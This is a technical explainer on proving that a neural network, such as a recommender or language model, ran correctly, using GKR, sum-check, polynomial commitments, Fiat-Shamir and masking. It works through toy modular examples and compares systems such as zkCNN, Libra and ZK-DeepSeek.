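Developers can also build a model from operations that are easy to prove. *Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses Homomorphic–Nonhomomorphic Decomposition (HND). HND splits the transformer, the standard design for language models, into a backbone that uses only additions and multiplications and small correction networks that handle the rest.

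| Ordinary transformer | HND backbone |
|---|---|
| Softmax, to decide how much each earlier token matters | Products of the tokens' vectors, multiplied by correction values |
| Division by the root mean square | Multiplication by a correction value |
| Smooth activation function | A quadratic, az² + bz |

The backbone needs no tables for exponentials or square roots. But the proof takes the correction values as given and doesn't show that the correction networks produced them. For the list (3, 4), the mean square is 12.5, so the right correction is 1/√12.5, or about 0.28. The proof would still pass if someone supplied 0.5. The smaller of the two models Liang and colleagues tested needs 18 correction values per token in each of its eight layers. They suggest that a separate party could recompute these values, but their system doesn't yet include this.

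The design still needs rounding. The prover publishes every quotient and remainder for an independent worker to check one by one, rather than using lookup arguments. For one layer and eight tokens, that means publishing about 260,000 integers. These integers expose the model's intermediate values, and the check relies on the worker not colluding with the prover.

Liang and colleagues report that, on three eight-token prompts, the fixed-point backbone's output after all eight layers differed from the floating-point version's by at most 0.014%. Both versions are the same HND model, so this doesn't show how much accuracy the design loses by giving up softmax. Measuring that loss would require a comparison with an ordinary transformer of the same size trained on the same text, which they don't report.

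Their other accuracy test does not settle this either. The smaller model reached a perplexity of 8.1, but 588 of the 42,534 test sequences first produced infinite or undefined results. After seeing these failures, the team chose a cap for some of the correction values and reran those sequences with it.

The simpler arithmetic also hasn't made checking fast so far. Proving one layer for eight tokens took about 41 seconds, and checking the proof took 2.3 times as long as running the layer again. Related redesigns have sped up homomorphic encryption, which computes on encrypted data and is also limited to additions and multiplications. *Encryption-Friendly LLM Architecture* describes a transformer built around Gaussian kernels and a fine-tuning method that needs less computation, which together made encrypted inference 2.3 times faster.

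## Checking the arithmetic layer by layer with the GKR protocol

Once a model is expressed as additions and multiplications in a finite field, its owner can use the GKR protocol to prove that it was run correctly. The verifier starts from the claimed output and works back towards the input. At each layer, it reduces a claim about that layer's values to a claim about the values one layer earlier. The last claim is about the input, and the verifier can check it directly if it has the input data.

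GKR is a *doubly efficient* interactive proof, meaning that it is efficient for both the prover and the verifier. Under the definition in MIT's lecture notes *GKR Protocol* (2026), an honest prover for a computation of T steps must finish in time polynomial in T, and preferably in a small multiple of T. The verifier may take little more time than it needs to read the input, plus some power of the logarithm of T. By contrast, in a protocol that Adi Shamir published in 1990, proving a computation with T steps and S bits of memory takes at least 2^(S log T) steps. For a program that ran for 1,024 steps in 20 bits of memory, that prover would need at least 2²⁰⁰ steps.

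Goldwasser and colleagues require only honest provers to be efficient. They assume no limit on a dishonest prover's computing power, so GKR's soundness doesn't depend on any problem being hard to solve.

The MIT notes describe a simpler scheme than GKR. The verifier asks for the two values that fed the final operation and checks that they give the claimed output. If the output is false but consistent with the two values, at least one of them must be false too. The verifier picks one at random, asks for the two values behind it, and continues down to the input. It is certain to detect a false output only if it picks a false value at every layer. With 20 layers, the chance of that can be as low as one in a million. GKR also works backwards from the output, but each of its claims depends on all the values in a layer, so the verifier doesn't have to guess which value is false.

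### Extending a table of values

Give the toy recommender's items two-bit labels: A is 00, B is 01, C is 10 and D is 11. For the user (2, 1), their scores are 5, 8, 6 and 5. The *multilinear extension* of this table is the unique polynomial that equals each item's score at its label and has degree at most one in each variable:

V(x₁, x₂) = 5(1 − x₁)(1 − x₂) + 8(1 − x₁)x₂ + 6x₁(1 − x₂) + 5x₁x₂

At B's label, x₁ is 0 and x₂ is 1. The factor (1 − x₁)x₂ is then 1, the other three are 0, and V is 8. The formula also works for any other numbers in the field. At (3, 5), the four factors are 8, −10, −12 and 15, so

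V(3, 5) = 5·8 − 8·10 − 6·12 + 5·15 = −37

which is 60 modulo 97. No item has the label (3, 5), but every item's score affects the result.

Here the scores are a polynomial's values at the labels, rather than its coefficients as in the earlier test for swapped scores. A sum over a table's entries therefore becomes a sum over bits. If the number of entries isn't a power of two, the prover pads the table with zeros.

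### Checking four scores against the weights

Suppose the provider sends the user all four scores. The user picks the point (3, 5) at random and uses it with the scores to compute 60. The user still has to check whether the committed weights also give 60.

Each score is the sum of two products, so the weights and the user's numbers need tables of their own. Let j be 0 for the first number in each pair and 1 for the second. The extended table of the user's numbers is u(j) = 2(1 − j) + 1j = 2 − j. Writing W for the extended table of the eight weights,

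V(x₁, x₂) = W(x₁, x₂, 0)·u(0) + W(x₁, x₂, 1)·u(1)

At the four labels, this equation is the rule for computing a score. It also holds everywhere else, because both sides have degree at most one in each of x₁ and x₂, and only one such polynomial takes those values at the labels.

The provider works out W at (3, 5). The first weights, 1, 4, 2 and 0, give 8 − 40 − 24 + 0 = −56. The second weights, 3, 0, 2 and 5, give 24 − 0 − 24 + 75 = 75. So W(3, 5, X) = −56 + 131X, and the provider sends the polynomial

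g(X) = (−56 + 131X)(2 − X)

It expands g and sends the three coefficients, 82, 27 and 63 modulo 97. The user checks that g(0) + g(1) equals the claimed value, −37. The sum matches because g(0) = −112 and g(1) = 75.

Many other polynomials would pass that check, so the user picks another random number, 4, and computes g(4) = 34. If g is correct, 34 must equal W(3, 5, 4) times u(4) modulo 97. The user knows that u(4) is 2 − 4 = −2, or 95, and that W(3, 5, 4) is −56 + 524 = 468, or 80. Dividing 80 × 95 by 97 leaves a remainder of 34, so the user accepts.

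A user who has the weights can compute the 80 directly. Otherwise, the user can get it from a polynomial commitment, which proves single values of a hidden table. The exchange still leaks information, because a user without the weights knows the factor 2 − X and can divide g by it. The result, −56 + 131X, gives two equations in the secret weights, so a system that keeps the weights secret has to disguise g as well.

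### A false score

Now let the provider claim that D scored 9, which would put it ahead of B. The false table gives 23 at (3, 5), because D's score is 4 too high and its factor there is 15. The honest g has a sum of 60, so the provider needs a different polynomial. It sends

30 + 38X + 22X²

The values at 0 and 1 are 30 and 90. They add up to 120, which is 23 modulo 97, so the first check passes. But at X = 4 this polynomial gives 49, while the weights and the user's numbers still give 80 × 95 = 34 modulo 97, so the user rejects the scores.

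The false polynomial agrees with the honest one at X = 2 and X = 3, the most points its degree allows. If the user had picked either of those values instead of 4, the lie would have passed.

The provider could also have escaped detection at the user's first random point. The false and true tables differ by 4x₁x₂, so they agree wherever a coordinate is zero, and the user picks such a point with probability just under 2/97. The second random choice adds another 2/97, so the false claim passes with probability at most about 4/97, or 4%. With the prime 2⁶¹ − 1, the same bound is less than 2 in 10¹⁸.

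### Longer sums and larger matrices

This exchange is the smallest case of *sum-check*, a protocol that Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan introduced in 1990. Each toy score is the sum of two products, so numbering them takes one bit and checking them takes one round. If each user had 4,096 numbers, each score would be the sum of 4,096 products. Numbering them would take 12 bits, so sum-check would take 12 rounds.

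In each round, the prover leaves one bit as a variable X and adds up the terms for every setting of the bits after it. This gives a polynomial in X of degree at most 2, which the prover sends to the verifier. The verifier checks that the polynomial's values at 0 and 1 add up to the previous claim, then replaces that bit with a random number. The new claim is about a sum with half as many terms. After 12 rounds no sum is left, and the verifier needs only one value from each of the two tables. In each round, a false claim has at most a 2/p chance of going undetected.

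Thaler (2013), in *Time-Optimal Interactive Proofs for Circuit Evaluation*, gives a version for multiplying two matrices, the operation that takes most of the time in a neural network. If C is the product of A and B, then for any random points r and s,

C(r, s) = the sum over all bit strings b of A(r, b)·B(b, s)

with each matrix extended like the score table. The prover can compute the product however it likes, then run sum-check on this equation.

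Multiplying two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices by the usual method takes 4,096³ multiplications and about as many additions, or about 1.4·10¹¹ operations in all. The extra work for the proof is proportional to 4,096², or about 17 million. Even at 50 operations for each of those 17 million, the proof would add less than 1%. The real overhead is higher because this comparison counts finite-field operations, while ordinary inference uses chips built for fast, low-precision arithmetic.

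Thaler compares this protocol with Rūsiņš Freivalds's 1977 check, which tests a matrix product by multiplying both sides of the claimed equation by a random vector. Freivalds's check requires just as little work from the prover, but the verifier has to see the whole product. In a neural network, the prover would therefore have to send every intermediate matrix. At 8 bytes per entry, a single matrix of this size takes up 134 megabytes. With sum-check, the prover sends three numbers in each of 12 rounds, or 288 bytes in total.

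The verifier saves work only if both matrices are large. Evaluating the extended table A at a random point takes about as many steps as A has entries, and so does multiplying A by a single vector. A verifier who scores one user and must evaluate the weights without help therefore saves nothing over running the recommender.

### The layer equation

GKR applies sum-check to any *arithmetic circuit*, a computation arranged in layers of gates. Each gate adds or multiplies two values from the layer before. In the toy recommender, the first layer has eight multiplication gates that multiply weights by user numbers, and the second has four addition gates that add the products to get the scores. Each product's label is its item's label followed by j, so B's two products, 8 and 0, have the labels 010 and 011.

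GKR numbers the layers from the output backwards, so the scores are layer 0, the products are layer 1 and the inputs are layer 2. Write Vᵢ(z) for the value of gate z in layer i. Two *selectors* describe the wiring. The value of addᵢ(z, x, y) is 1 if gate z adds the values of gates x and y in the next layer, and 0 otherwise. The selector multᵢ does the same for multiplication. Then

Vᵢ(z) = the sum over all x and y of addᵢ(z, x, y)·(Vᵢ₊₁(x) + Vᵢ₊₁(y)) + multᵢ(z, x, y)·Vᵢ₊₁(x)·Vᵢ₊₁(y)

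The sum for B's score has 64 terms, one for each ordered pair of products. The selectors are 0 in every term except the one where x is 010 and y is 011, which leaves 8 + 0 = 8.

This equation is a long way to write an addition, but it stays true when extended tables replace Vᵢ, Vᵢ₊₁ and both selectors, so z can be a random point such as (3, 5). The verifier can't simply apply the layer's operation to extended values. If the next operation squared the scores, for example, the squares 25, 64, 36 and 25 would extend to 85 at (3, 5), but squaring the extended score, 60, gives 11.

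The prover and verifier run sum-check over the bits of x and y. At the end, the verifier has a random point for x and another for y, and needs the values of the selectors and Vᵢ₊₁ at those points. It computes the selector values from the wiring. The prover supplies the two values of Vᵢ₊₁, which the verifier treats as claims to check in the next layer.

### Two claims into one

Checking each layer turns one claim into two. If the verifier pursued both separately, it would have about a million claims after 20 layers, so GKR merges the two into one at each layer.

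The wiring of the toy example's addition layer is simple enough to produce a pair of claims without sum-check. Each score is the sum of the products with j = 0 and j = 1, so the extended tables satisfy V₀(3, 5) = V₁(3, 5, 0) + V₁(3, 5, 1). The prover claims that the two values on the right are 82 and 75, which add up to 157, or 60 modulo 97.

To merge them, the verifier draws a line through the two points. Here the line is (3, 5, t), which passes through the first point at t = 0 and the second at t = 1. The prover sends a polynomial h(t) that gives the value of V₁ everywhere on the line:

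h(t) = 82 + 90t

The verifier checks that h(0) = 82 and h(1) = 172 ≡ 75 (mod p), then picks a random t, say 4. Since h(4) = 442 ≡ 54 (mod p), the only claim left to check is V₁(3, 5, 4) = 54. If either original claim was false, h can't be the true polynomial, and it will give the wrong value at nearly every t. In general, h can have degree up to the number of bits in a gate's label, so with 20-bit labels a false claim passes this step with probability at most 20/p.

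*Libra* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) uses a newer method that doesn't need the line. The verifier multiplies the two claims by random numbers, adds the results, and runs one sum-check on the total. The MIT notes describe another method, which runs a separate sum-check for each claim but uses the same random numbers in both. Both sum-checks then end at the same pair of points, so the number of claims stays at two.

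After the merge, the prover and verifier repeat the procedure for the next layer. In the toy example, one more sum-check reduces the claim about the products to claims about the weights and the user's numbers. The matrix protocol reached these in one step because it handles the products and their sums together.

In a complete recommender, the scores would be a middle layer that the user never sees. The claim about them would come from the part of the circuit that compares them and picks the winner.

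At the input layer, the verifier itself evaluates the extended table of the public input. If part of the input is secret, the prover usually commits to that part before the protocol starts, and the verifier uses the commitment scheme to check the final claim about it (Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov, 2025). *How to Prove False Statements*, the paper that describes this arrangement, also shows that a version of the protocol that replaces the verifier's random choices with hashes can accept false claims about specially built circuits.

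### What the prover and verifier pay

For a circuit with S gates in d layers and an input of length n, the original theorem of Goldwasser and colleagues gives a prover time polynomial in S. The verifier's time is n times a polynomial in d and log S, and the number of bits exchanged is d times a power of log S. The theorem allows a false claim to pass up to half the time, but repeating the protocol or using a larger field can reduce that rate.

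The factor d makes GKR best suited to wide, shallow circuits. If each of a million gates depends on the output of the one before, the circuit has a million layers, and the verifier saves no work compared with running the computation itself. Neural networks fit better because thousands or millions of operations in a layer can run at the same time.

For a circuit of about a million gates in 20 layers, the MIT notes estimate a proof of a few hundred field elements, or a few kilobytes. That seems low, because such a circuit has about 52,000 gates per layer, so labels need 16 bits and each layer needs 32 rounds. With three numbers per round, the total is about 1,900 numbers, or 15 kilobytes with a 61-bit prime. By comparison, the values of all the gates would take up 8 megabytes.

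The wiring also has to follow a pattern. The verifier must evaluate the selectors at random points, and if the gates are connected arbitrarily, this takes as long as reading the whole circuit. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore require circuits that a program can print using memory proportional to log S. The verifier can then work from the short program instead of the circuit. The toy's wiring rule, "add the two products whose labels start with the item's label", is the same length for four items as for forty million. The formula for its selector grows only with the length of the labels, which increases from 2 bits to 26.

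GKR can still check an irregular circuit if the verifier processes the wiring once in advance. The wiring doesn't depend on the input, so the verifier can reuse that work across many runs. Thaler also gives a protocol for checking the same irregular circuit on many inputs, such as one model applied to thousands of users. The verifier then needs to process the wiring of only one copy.

The bound on the prover's time was too loose to be practical. Written out directly, the sum-check for one layer covers every combination of a gate and two gates in the next layer, so the work can grow as S³. Three papers brought it down to a multiple of S:

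| How the prover computes its messages | Work, ignoring constant factors | For a million gates |
|---|---|---|
| Add up every term | S³ | 10¹⁸ |
| Skip the terms where the selectors are 0 | S log S | 2·10⁷ |
| Group the gates so that the work halves each round (regular wiring only) | S | 10⁶ |
| Sum over x first and y second (any layered circuit) | S | 10⁶ |

Cormode, Mitzenmacher and Thaler (2011), in *Practical Verified Computation with Streaming Interactive Proofs*, made the first of these improvements. They noticed that each gate contributes to only one term of the sum. They also built and tested the protocol, but judged their general-purpose version not yet practical for everyday use.

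Their verifier doesn't need to store its input. In their example, a retailer forwards each sale to a cloud service because it can't keep the records itself. The retailer picks its random point beforehand and keeps it secret. As it sends each sale, it adds that sale's contribution to a running total. After the last sale, the total equals the value of the extended table at that point.

Thaler removed the logarithmic factor from the prover's running time for circuits with regular wiring. On the problems tested, the new prover ran 200 to 250 times as fast as Cormode and colleagues' prover, and took less than ten times as long as an ordinary program evaluating the same circuit without a proof. A version for graphics processors was about 30 times faster still.

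In *Libra*, Xie and colleagues reached the same growth rate for any layered circuit. They split each layer's sum-check into two halves, one for x and one for y. Before each half, the prover goes through the gates once and builds a table, which then halves in size every round. They tested it by proving 511 computations of the hash function SHA-256. With the secret inputs hidden, the proof took 201 seconds to make and 0.71 seconds to check, and was 51 kilobytes long. An older system of a different type, libSNARK, took 360 seconds to make its proof, but that proof was only 0.13 kilobytes long and took 2 milliseconds to check. *Libra*'s verifier is still fast only when the circuit's wiring is regular.

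The chance of error grows with the number of layers, roughly as (d log S)/p. In the circuit with a million gates, each layer has 32 rounds and one merge, which together add at most 80/p to the chance of error if the merge uses a line. Over 20 layers, the bound is 1,600/p. With p = 97 this is above 1 and therefore uninformative, but with p = 2⁶¹ − 1 it is below one in 10¹⁵.

### The first neural networks

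SafetyNets, the 2017 system by Ghodsi and colleagues, combined Thaler's matrix protocol with a new sum-check for activation functions, which neural networks apply to each value between matrix multiplications. At the time, nobody had an efficient way to prove the usual activation functions, so SafetyNets replaced them with squaring. It also replaced max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small region of an image, with sums. The final layer kept its softmax, which the client computed from values the server sent.

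Squaring did little harm to accuracy on the three tasks tested, but made the numbers grow quickly. On handwritten digits with random backgrounds, scaling both weights and inputs by 4 before rounding gave an error rate of 19%, and scaling by 16 reduced it to 3.6%. At a scale of 64, some values reached 5.6·10²¹, far more than a field with the prime 2⁶¹ − 1 can hold. For two of the three tasks, the team had to use the larger prime 2¹²⁷ − 1.

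The timing tests used a speech recognition network with three hidden layers of 2,000 neurons each. The server processed inputs in batches of 256 to 2,048 and produced one proof per batch. Multiplying a hidden layer's weights by 2,048 inputs takes about 8 billion multiplications, while proving that step takes a constant multiple of 8 million operations. Producing proofs added 5% to the server's running time. The two sides exchanged less than 8 kilobytes, and the chance of missing an error was below one in a billion.

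The client saved computation by checking inputs in batches, because each proof required it to evaluate the weights at a random point, which took the same work for one input as for 2,048. If any answer was wrong, the client rejected the whole batch and could not tell which answer had caused the failure.

*zkCNN* (Liu, Xie and Zhang, 2021) removes several of these limits. Its proofs hide the weights, which the SafetyNets client had to know. They also cover max pooling and ReLU, a standard activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The system is for convolutional networks, which slide small grids of weights across an image. It introduces a sum-check for this operation in which, as with matrix multiplication, the extra work of proving grows more slowly than the work of computing the result.

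They tested it on VGG16, an image classifier with 16 layers and 15 million parameters. Proving one prediction took 88.3 seconds, which they report is 1,264 times faster than earlier schemes. The proof was 341 kilobytes long and took 59.3 milliseconds to check. The same method could prove the secret network's accuracy on a public set of 20 images. VGG16 was large for a proof in 2021, but Qwen2.5-32B, the language model that Solberg proved in 2026, has about 2,000 times as many parameters.

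Proving VGG16 predictions has since become much faster. Qu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *VerfCNN, Optimal Complexity zkSNARK for Convolutional Neural Networks*, cut the time to 12.6 seconds with a new protocol for convolutions that have many input and output channels. The prover's work on each convolution is proportional to the size of its input and output. Proving a prediction takes about ten times as long as running the network on an ordinary processor. Qu and colleagues put the overhead of general-purpose proof systems at more than a thousandfold.

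## Making the proof short, non-interactive and private

With GKR, the toy recommender's user must exchange messages with the provider, and the proof convinces nobody else, since an outsider can't tell whether the challenges were random. For the last check, the user also needs W(3, 5, 4), a value computed from the secret weights. The provider says it is 80, but the user can't yet confirm that.

### Proving one value of a hidden table

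A *polynomial commitment* is a short string that fixes a polynomial and lets the polynomial's owner prove its value at any chosen point. *Constant-Size Commitments to Polynomials and Their Applications* (Kate, Zaverucha and Goldberg, 2010) introduced the scheme now called KZG, for polynomials in one variable. The weight table's polynomial has three variables, so the toy example needs a later version of KZG that handles several. *mle pcs*, an online catalogue of such schemes, traces that version to a 2013 paper by Papamanthou, Shi and Tamassia.

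The scheme hides a number n as gⁿ, where g is a fixed element of a suitable group. Computing gⁿ is easy, but nobody knows a practical way to get n back. Anyone can still multiply a hidden number by a known one, or add two hidden numbers, since gᵃ·gᵇ = gᵃ⁺ᵇ. A *pairing*, a function that exists on certain elliptic curves, also lets anyone check a claimed product of two hidden numbers.

A setup procedure first picks a secret point, say (2, 6, 9). It publishes the hidden forms of 1, 2, 6 and 9 and of the products 12, 18, 54 and 108, then destroys the point. Multiplied out, the extended weight table is

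W = 1 + x₁ + 3x₂ + 2x₃ − 5x₁x₂ − 2x₁x₃ − 6x₂x₃ + 11x₁x₂x₃

The provider multiplies each of the eight published values by its coefficient and adds the results. W(2, 6, 9) is 807, or 31 modulo 97, so the sum is the hidden form of 31. The provider publishes this sum as its commitment before any requests arrive.

To prove that W(3, 5, 4) is 80, the provider finds polynomials q₁, q₂ and q₃ that satisfy

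W − 80 = (x₁ − 3)·q₁ + (x₂ − 5)·q₂ + (x₃ − 4)·q₃

They exist only if 80 is correct, because the right side is zero at (3, 5, 4). Here q₁ is 1 − 5x₂ − 2x₃ + 11x₂x₃, q₂ is −12 + 27x₃ and q₃ is 34. At the secret point they equal 62, 37 and 34. The provider sends these three values in hidden form, and the user checks with the pairing that

31 − 80 = (2 − 3)·62 + (6 − 5)·37 + (9 − 4)·34

Both sides are 48 modulo 97. The user does this arithmetic on hidden numbers and never learns the 31, the 62 or the secret point. Once the user has confirmed the 80, they can finish the GKR check without the weights.

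Anyone who kept the secret point could cheat. The provider could claim 81 by sending 92 in place of 34, and both sides would come to 47. Many people therefore usually run the setup together, and it is safe if at least one of them destroys their share of the secret. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024) uses KZG partly because a setup with 75 participants already existed.

### Commitments from hashes

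Hash-based schemes need no secret point. The provider can compute W(3, 5, 4) by folding the table in half three times. Folding with a number r replaces each pair of entries a and b with (1 − r)a + rb.

| Step | First weights | Second weights |
|---|---|---|
| Start (A, B, C, D) | 1, 4, 2, 0 | 3, 0, 2, 5 |
| Fold with 3 (A with C, B with D) | 4, −8 | 0, 15 |
| Fold with 5 | −56 | 75 |
| Fold with 4 (first with second) | 468, which is 80 modulo 97 | |

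The user has to check the folding without reading the whole table, so the provider encodes the table first. As in the earlier test for swapped scores, it uses the eight weights as the coefficients of a polynomial, then lists that polynomial's values at 16 points. The lists for two different tables agree in at most 7 of the 16 places.

The provider puts the list in a *Merkle tree* by hashing the entries in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, and so on until one hash is left, which is the commitment. To reveal one of the 16 entries, the provider sends it with the four hashes needed to recompute the commitment from it.

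Each time the provider folds the table, it gets an encoded list half as long and commits to that list too. The user opens a few random positions and checks that the entries in each list match those in the next. Real systems use a fresh random number for each fold, chosen after the provider has committed to the previous list. They also use a sum-check to tie the result to the requested point. Solberg's Sable works this way and opens 153 random positions in each column of weights.

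Campagnaro, Callegari and colleagues, in *KZG vs IPA vs FRI*, compare KZG with FRI, the best-known method for testing such folds, and with inner product arguments (IPA), which use elliptic curves but no secret setup:

| | KZG | IPA | FRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret setup | Yes | No | No |
| Proof of one value | About 48 bytes | 1.5–3 KB | 40–200 KB |
| Work to check it | Two pairings | Grows with the polynomial | Many hashes |
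| Likely to survive quantum computers | No | No | Yes |

A quantum computer could recover KZG's secret point from the published values and then forge proofs. Hash functions have no known weakness of that kind.

The prover's speed matters most for a large model, because the prover commits to intermediate values as well as weights. In the benchmarks that Campagnaro and colleagues cite, a laptop committed to about 10 million values a second with the fastest FRI program and about 1 million with KZG. On a 96-core server, the FRI program was only two or three times as fast as KZG. Sable's proof for a 16,384-token sequence commits to about 600 billion values, which would take 17 hours at the faster laptop rate and a week at the slower one. KZG needs a prime of around 255 bits, while hash-based schemes can use a 31-bit prime like Sable's, which suits ordinary processors much better.

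The number of positions to open depends on how closely an invalid list can resemble a valid one. *SoK* (Skatharoudis, 2026), a survey of hash-based schemes, reports that nearly all deployed systems have relied on unproven conjectures to open fewer positions. Mathematicians disproved the strongest forms of those conjectures in late 2025. The survey calls the practical effect modest, since weaker proven bounds still hold, and Sable already uses proven bounds.

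### Replacing the user's questions with hashes

The verifier in GKR sends nothing except random numbers. The *Fiat-Shamir transform*, which Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir published in 1986, lets the prover get those numbers from a hash function instead. In the toy:

1. The provider hashes the full claim: the architecture, the commitment, the user's numbers (2, 1), any nonce and the four scores. The hash gives the point (3, 5).
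2. It computes the sum-check polynomial, with coefficients 82, 27 and 63, and hashes these together with everything before them. The hash gives 4.
3. It proves that W(3, 5, 4) is 80 and sends the user the whole record.

The user recomputes both hashes, confirms that they give (3, 5) and 4, and makes the same checks as before. Anyone else can do the same, even years later. If the provider changes a coefficient, the 4 changes too, so the provider still can't choose a polynomial to suit the challenge. Sable draws about a million challenges per proof this way.

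However, a failed lie exposes the provider in a conversation, whereas with hashes the provider can privately try one false polynomial after another until the hash gives a point where the lie passes. Each polynomial in the toy example has at most two such points out of 97, so a cheat would need about 49 tries. A chance of 2 in 10¹⁸ is low enough for a conversation, but too high against someone with enough hashing hardware.

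Solberg puts the error of Sable's interactive version at 2⁻¹⁰³. A prover that computes Q hashes can raise that by at most a factor of Q, so after 2⁶⁰ hashes a false claim would still pass with probability below one in eight trillion. Part of this margin comes from requiring the prover, before it learns which positions it must open, to find a number whose hash meets a condition that about one in a billion hashes satisfy. An honest prover does this once, but a cheating prover has to do it again for every retry.

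These calculations assume that the hash function is a *random oracle*, a public function that returns a random output for each new input and the same output whenever that input is repeated. A real hash function is a short program, so it can't be a random oracle. The failures found so far come from specially built circuits, like those of Khovratovich and colleagues, or from programs that leave part of the claim out of the hash.

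### Arguments, and what it means to know the weights

GKR on its own is a *proof* in the strict sense because it is sound against any prover, however powerful. Adding a short commitment or Fiat-Shamir makes it an *argument*, which is sound only against provers with limited computing power. A prover with unlimited computing power could work out KZG's secret point, or search for a hash that lets a false claim pass.

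Arguments must also have *knowledge soundness*, because many weight tables produce the same commitment and some of them would make D win. In the toy example, about 17,000 of the 1,679,616 possible tables produce any given commitment.

Knowledge soundness requires an *extractor*, a procedure that can recover the weights from any prover that convinces the verifier. The extractor runs the prover's program until it has committed, has it evaluate W at one point, then rewinds it to the commitment and has it evaluate W at another. The values at eight suitable points give eight linear equations, which determine the eight weights. A provider whose real table makes B win could therefore prove that D won only if it knew a second table with the same commitment, which nobody can find at realistic sizes. The extractor exists only in the security proof, since a real user can't rewind the provider's computer.

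Joe Kilian gave the first short argument for general computations in 1992. His prover writes out a very long proof, encoded so that any error appears in many places, puts it in a Merkle tree and reveals only the few positions the verifier asks for. In 1994, Silvio Micali used hashes to choose the positions, so the prover and verifier no longer had to exchange messages back and forth. The written proofs were far too long to produce in practice, and later systems replaced them with polynomials. In 2012, Nir Bitansky, Ran Canetti, Alessandro Chiesa and Eran Tromer introduced the term SNARK, short for *succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge*. Groth16 followed in 2016, hash-based STARKs in 2018 and Plonk in 2019. Chiesa also worked on Anthropic's FlashProve.

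### Hiding the weights with random polynomials

A short proof can still leak the model's secret weights. The toy's sum-check polynomial reveals two equations in the weights per request, so a user who makes four requests will almost always have enough to solve for all eight. Solberg calculates that the same leak at full scale would reveal every weight of the model after about 19,000 Sable proofs.

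The usual remedy is *masking*, which adds random polynomials whose effect the user can cancel without learning what they hide. The toy example needs two masks.

The first hides the 80. The provider picks a random number R, say 5, commits to it, and replaces W with W + R·x₃(1 − x₃). Every real weight has x₃ equal to 0 or 1, so the extra term is zero for all of them and the table doesn't change. At x₃ = 4 the extra term is −60, so the user sees 20 instead of 80. KZG commitments can be added together, so the user combines the commitments to W and R and checks the 20 against the result.

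The second mask hides the sum-check polynomial, which is now 82 + 37X + 48X² + 5X³. The provider commits to a random polynomial

m(X) = 10 + 40X + 33X² + 20X³

and states that m(0) + m(1) is 16. The user picks a random multiplier, 6, and the provider adds 6m to its polynomial and sends

45 + 83X + 52X² + 28X³

The masked polynomial's values at 0 and 1 should add up to the old claim of 60 plus 6 × 16, which is 59 modulo 97, and they do. At X = 4 the masked polynomial is 91. The provider proves that m(4) is 38, and subtracting 6 × 38 leaves 57, which equals 20 × 95 modulo 97, so the user accepts. A provider that misstated m's sum to hide a false score would have had to guess the 6 in advance.

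The commitment also needs randomness, or a user could find the toy's weights by trying every table. Kate and colleagues give a second version of their scheme that adds a random polynomial to the committed one. This hides the weights even from someone with unlimited computing power, so a future quantum computer could forge proofs but couldn't recover the weights from an old commitment.

Libra's method masks a 12-round sum-check with one short random polynomial per round. This takes 25 random numbers in all, while a mask with every possible term would need 531,441. Song masks the sums of fractions in lookup arguments. For 16.8 million fractions, a graphics processor produced a 30 KB masked proof in 2.04 seconds. Dalal's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes VEIL, a tool from the company Succinct that adds zero knowledge to hash-based systems with about 3% more proving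 work.

Hiding the weights can also limit how many times a commitment can be used. According to Solberg, FlashProve's commitment to a model can serve at most 688,127 batches of requests, probably because each batch uses up some of the randomness that protects the weights. After that, the provider has to publish a new commitment, and someone has to confirm that it belongs to the same model.

### Choosing a proof system

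A builder can use a system based on sum-check, a general constraint system or a virtual machine. The differences are clear in one matrix product from DeepSeek-V3, a language model with 671 billion parameters. The model multiplies a 24 by 7,168 matrix, with one row per token, by a 7,168 by 512 weight matrix, which takes about 88 million multiplications.

Sum-check suits matrix multiplication best because its extra work grows only with the size of the two matrices, about 3.8 million entries. The prover doesn't have to commit to the 88 million separate products. Sable, zkCNN and FlashProve all use sum-check. Their drawback is that specialists have to design the protocol around the model's operations, and the proofs tend to be large.

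General constraint systems such as Groth16 and Plonk accept any computation written as equations. Tools such as ezkl can translate a model into these equations automatically. Groth16 has the smallest proofs, at under 200 bytes, but needs a new secret setup for every circuit, so a provider would have to repeat the setup whenever it changed the model's architecture. Plonk's setup works for any circuit up to a maximum size. Its proofs are two to five times as large as Groth16's, according to *Zero-Knowledge Proof Frameworks* (2025), but still a few kilobytes at most.

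Writing out the DeepSeek product directly would take 88 million equations. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Wang, 2025) avoids this with a random test similar to sum-check. The test combines all the output entries into one polynomial in a random number z and compares it with a matching combination of the inputs and weights, which takes about 3.8 million steps. Each step still becomes part of a circuit over a large prime, and proving this one product took 204,138 seconds (almost 57 hours) on a desktop computer.

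About 95% of that time went on the weights, and Wang proposes reusing this part for later inputs. That looks unsafe as described, because the saved work is tied to one value of z. A provider that reuses it knows z before choosing its output, and could look for a false output that passes the test at that value.

The third option is to prove that a virtual processor ran an ordinary program correctly. Jolt, which Thaler discusses in *A technical FAQ on Lasso, Jolt, and recent advancements in SNARK design*, does this for RISC-V, a standard set of processor instructions. Developers can keep their existing code, but the proof covers every instruction. With two loads, a multiplication and an addition for each term, the DeepSeek product would take at least 350 million instructions. A special instruction for matrix products could avoid most of these, but proving it would require a sum-check or something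 similar.

Virtual machines make more sense for the code around a model, such as rules that filter candidates or remove out-of-stock items. These rules change often and involve little arithmetic. A recommender could use sum-check for the scores and a virtual machine for the filters, as long as both proofs refer to the same commitment to the scores. Otherwise the provider could prove that it ran the filters on a different list of scores.

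### Proofs about proofs

Checking a proof is itself a computation, so a prover can prove that it ran the check and got "accept". This is called *recursion*. A circuit that checks two proofs turns them into one, and repeating this merges any number of proofs into a single proof of fixed size.

Wang used recursion to build ZK-DeepSeek, an integer version of DeepSeek-V3. For the matrix product above, the prover cuts the inputs and the weights into 64 segments each, proves every segment, pairs them up and merges the 64 results in a tree. The proofs use Kimchi, a variant of Plonk that needs no secret setup. They alternate between two elliptic curves because each curve's arithmetic is suited to checking proofs made on the other.

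| Part of the model, for 24 tokens | Time to prove | Size of final proof | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing experts (the parts of the model to use) | 2,447 s | 32–36 KB | 0.36 s |
| Looking up token vectors | 4,823 s | 32–36 KB | 0.34 s |
| Softmax in one layer | 39,456 s | 32–36 KB | 0.36 s |
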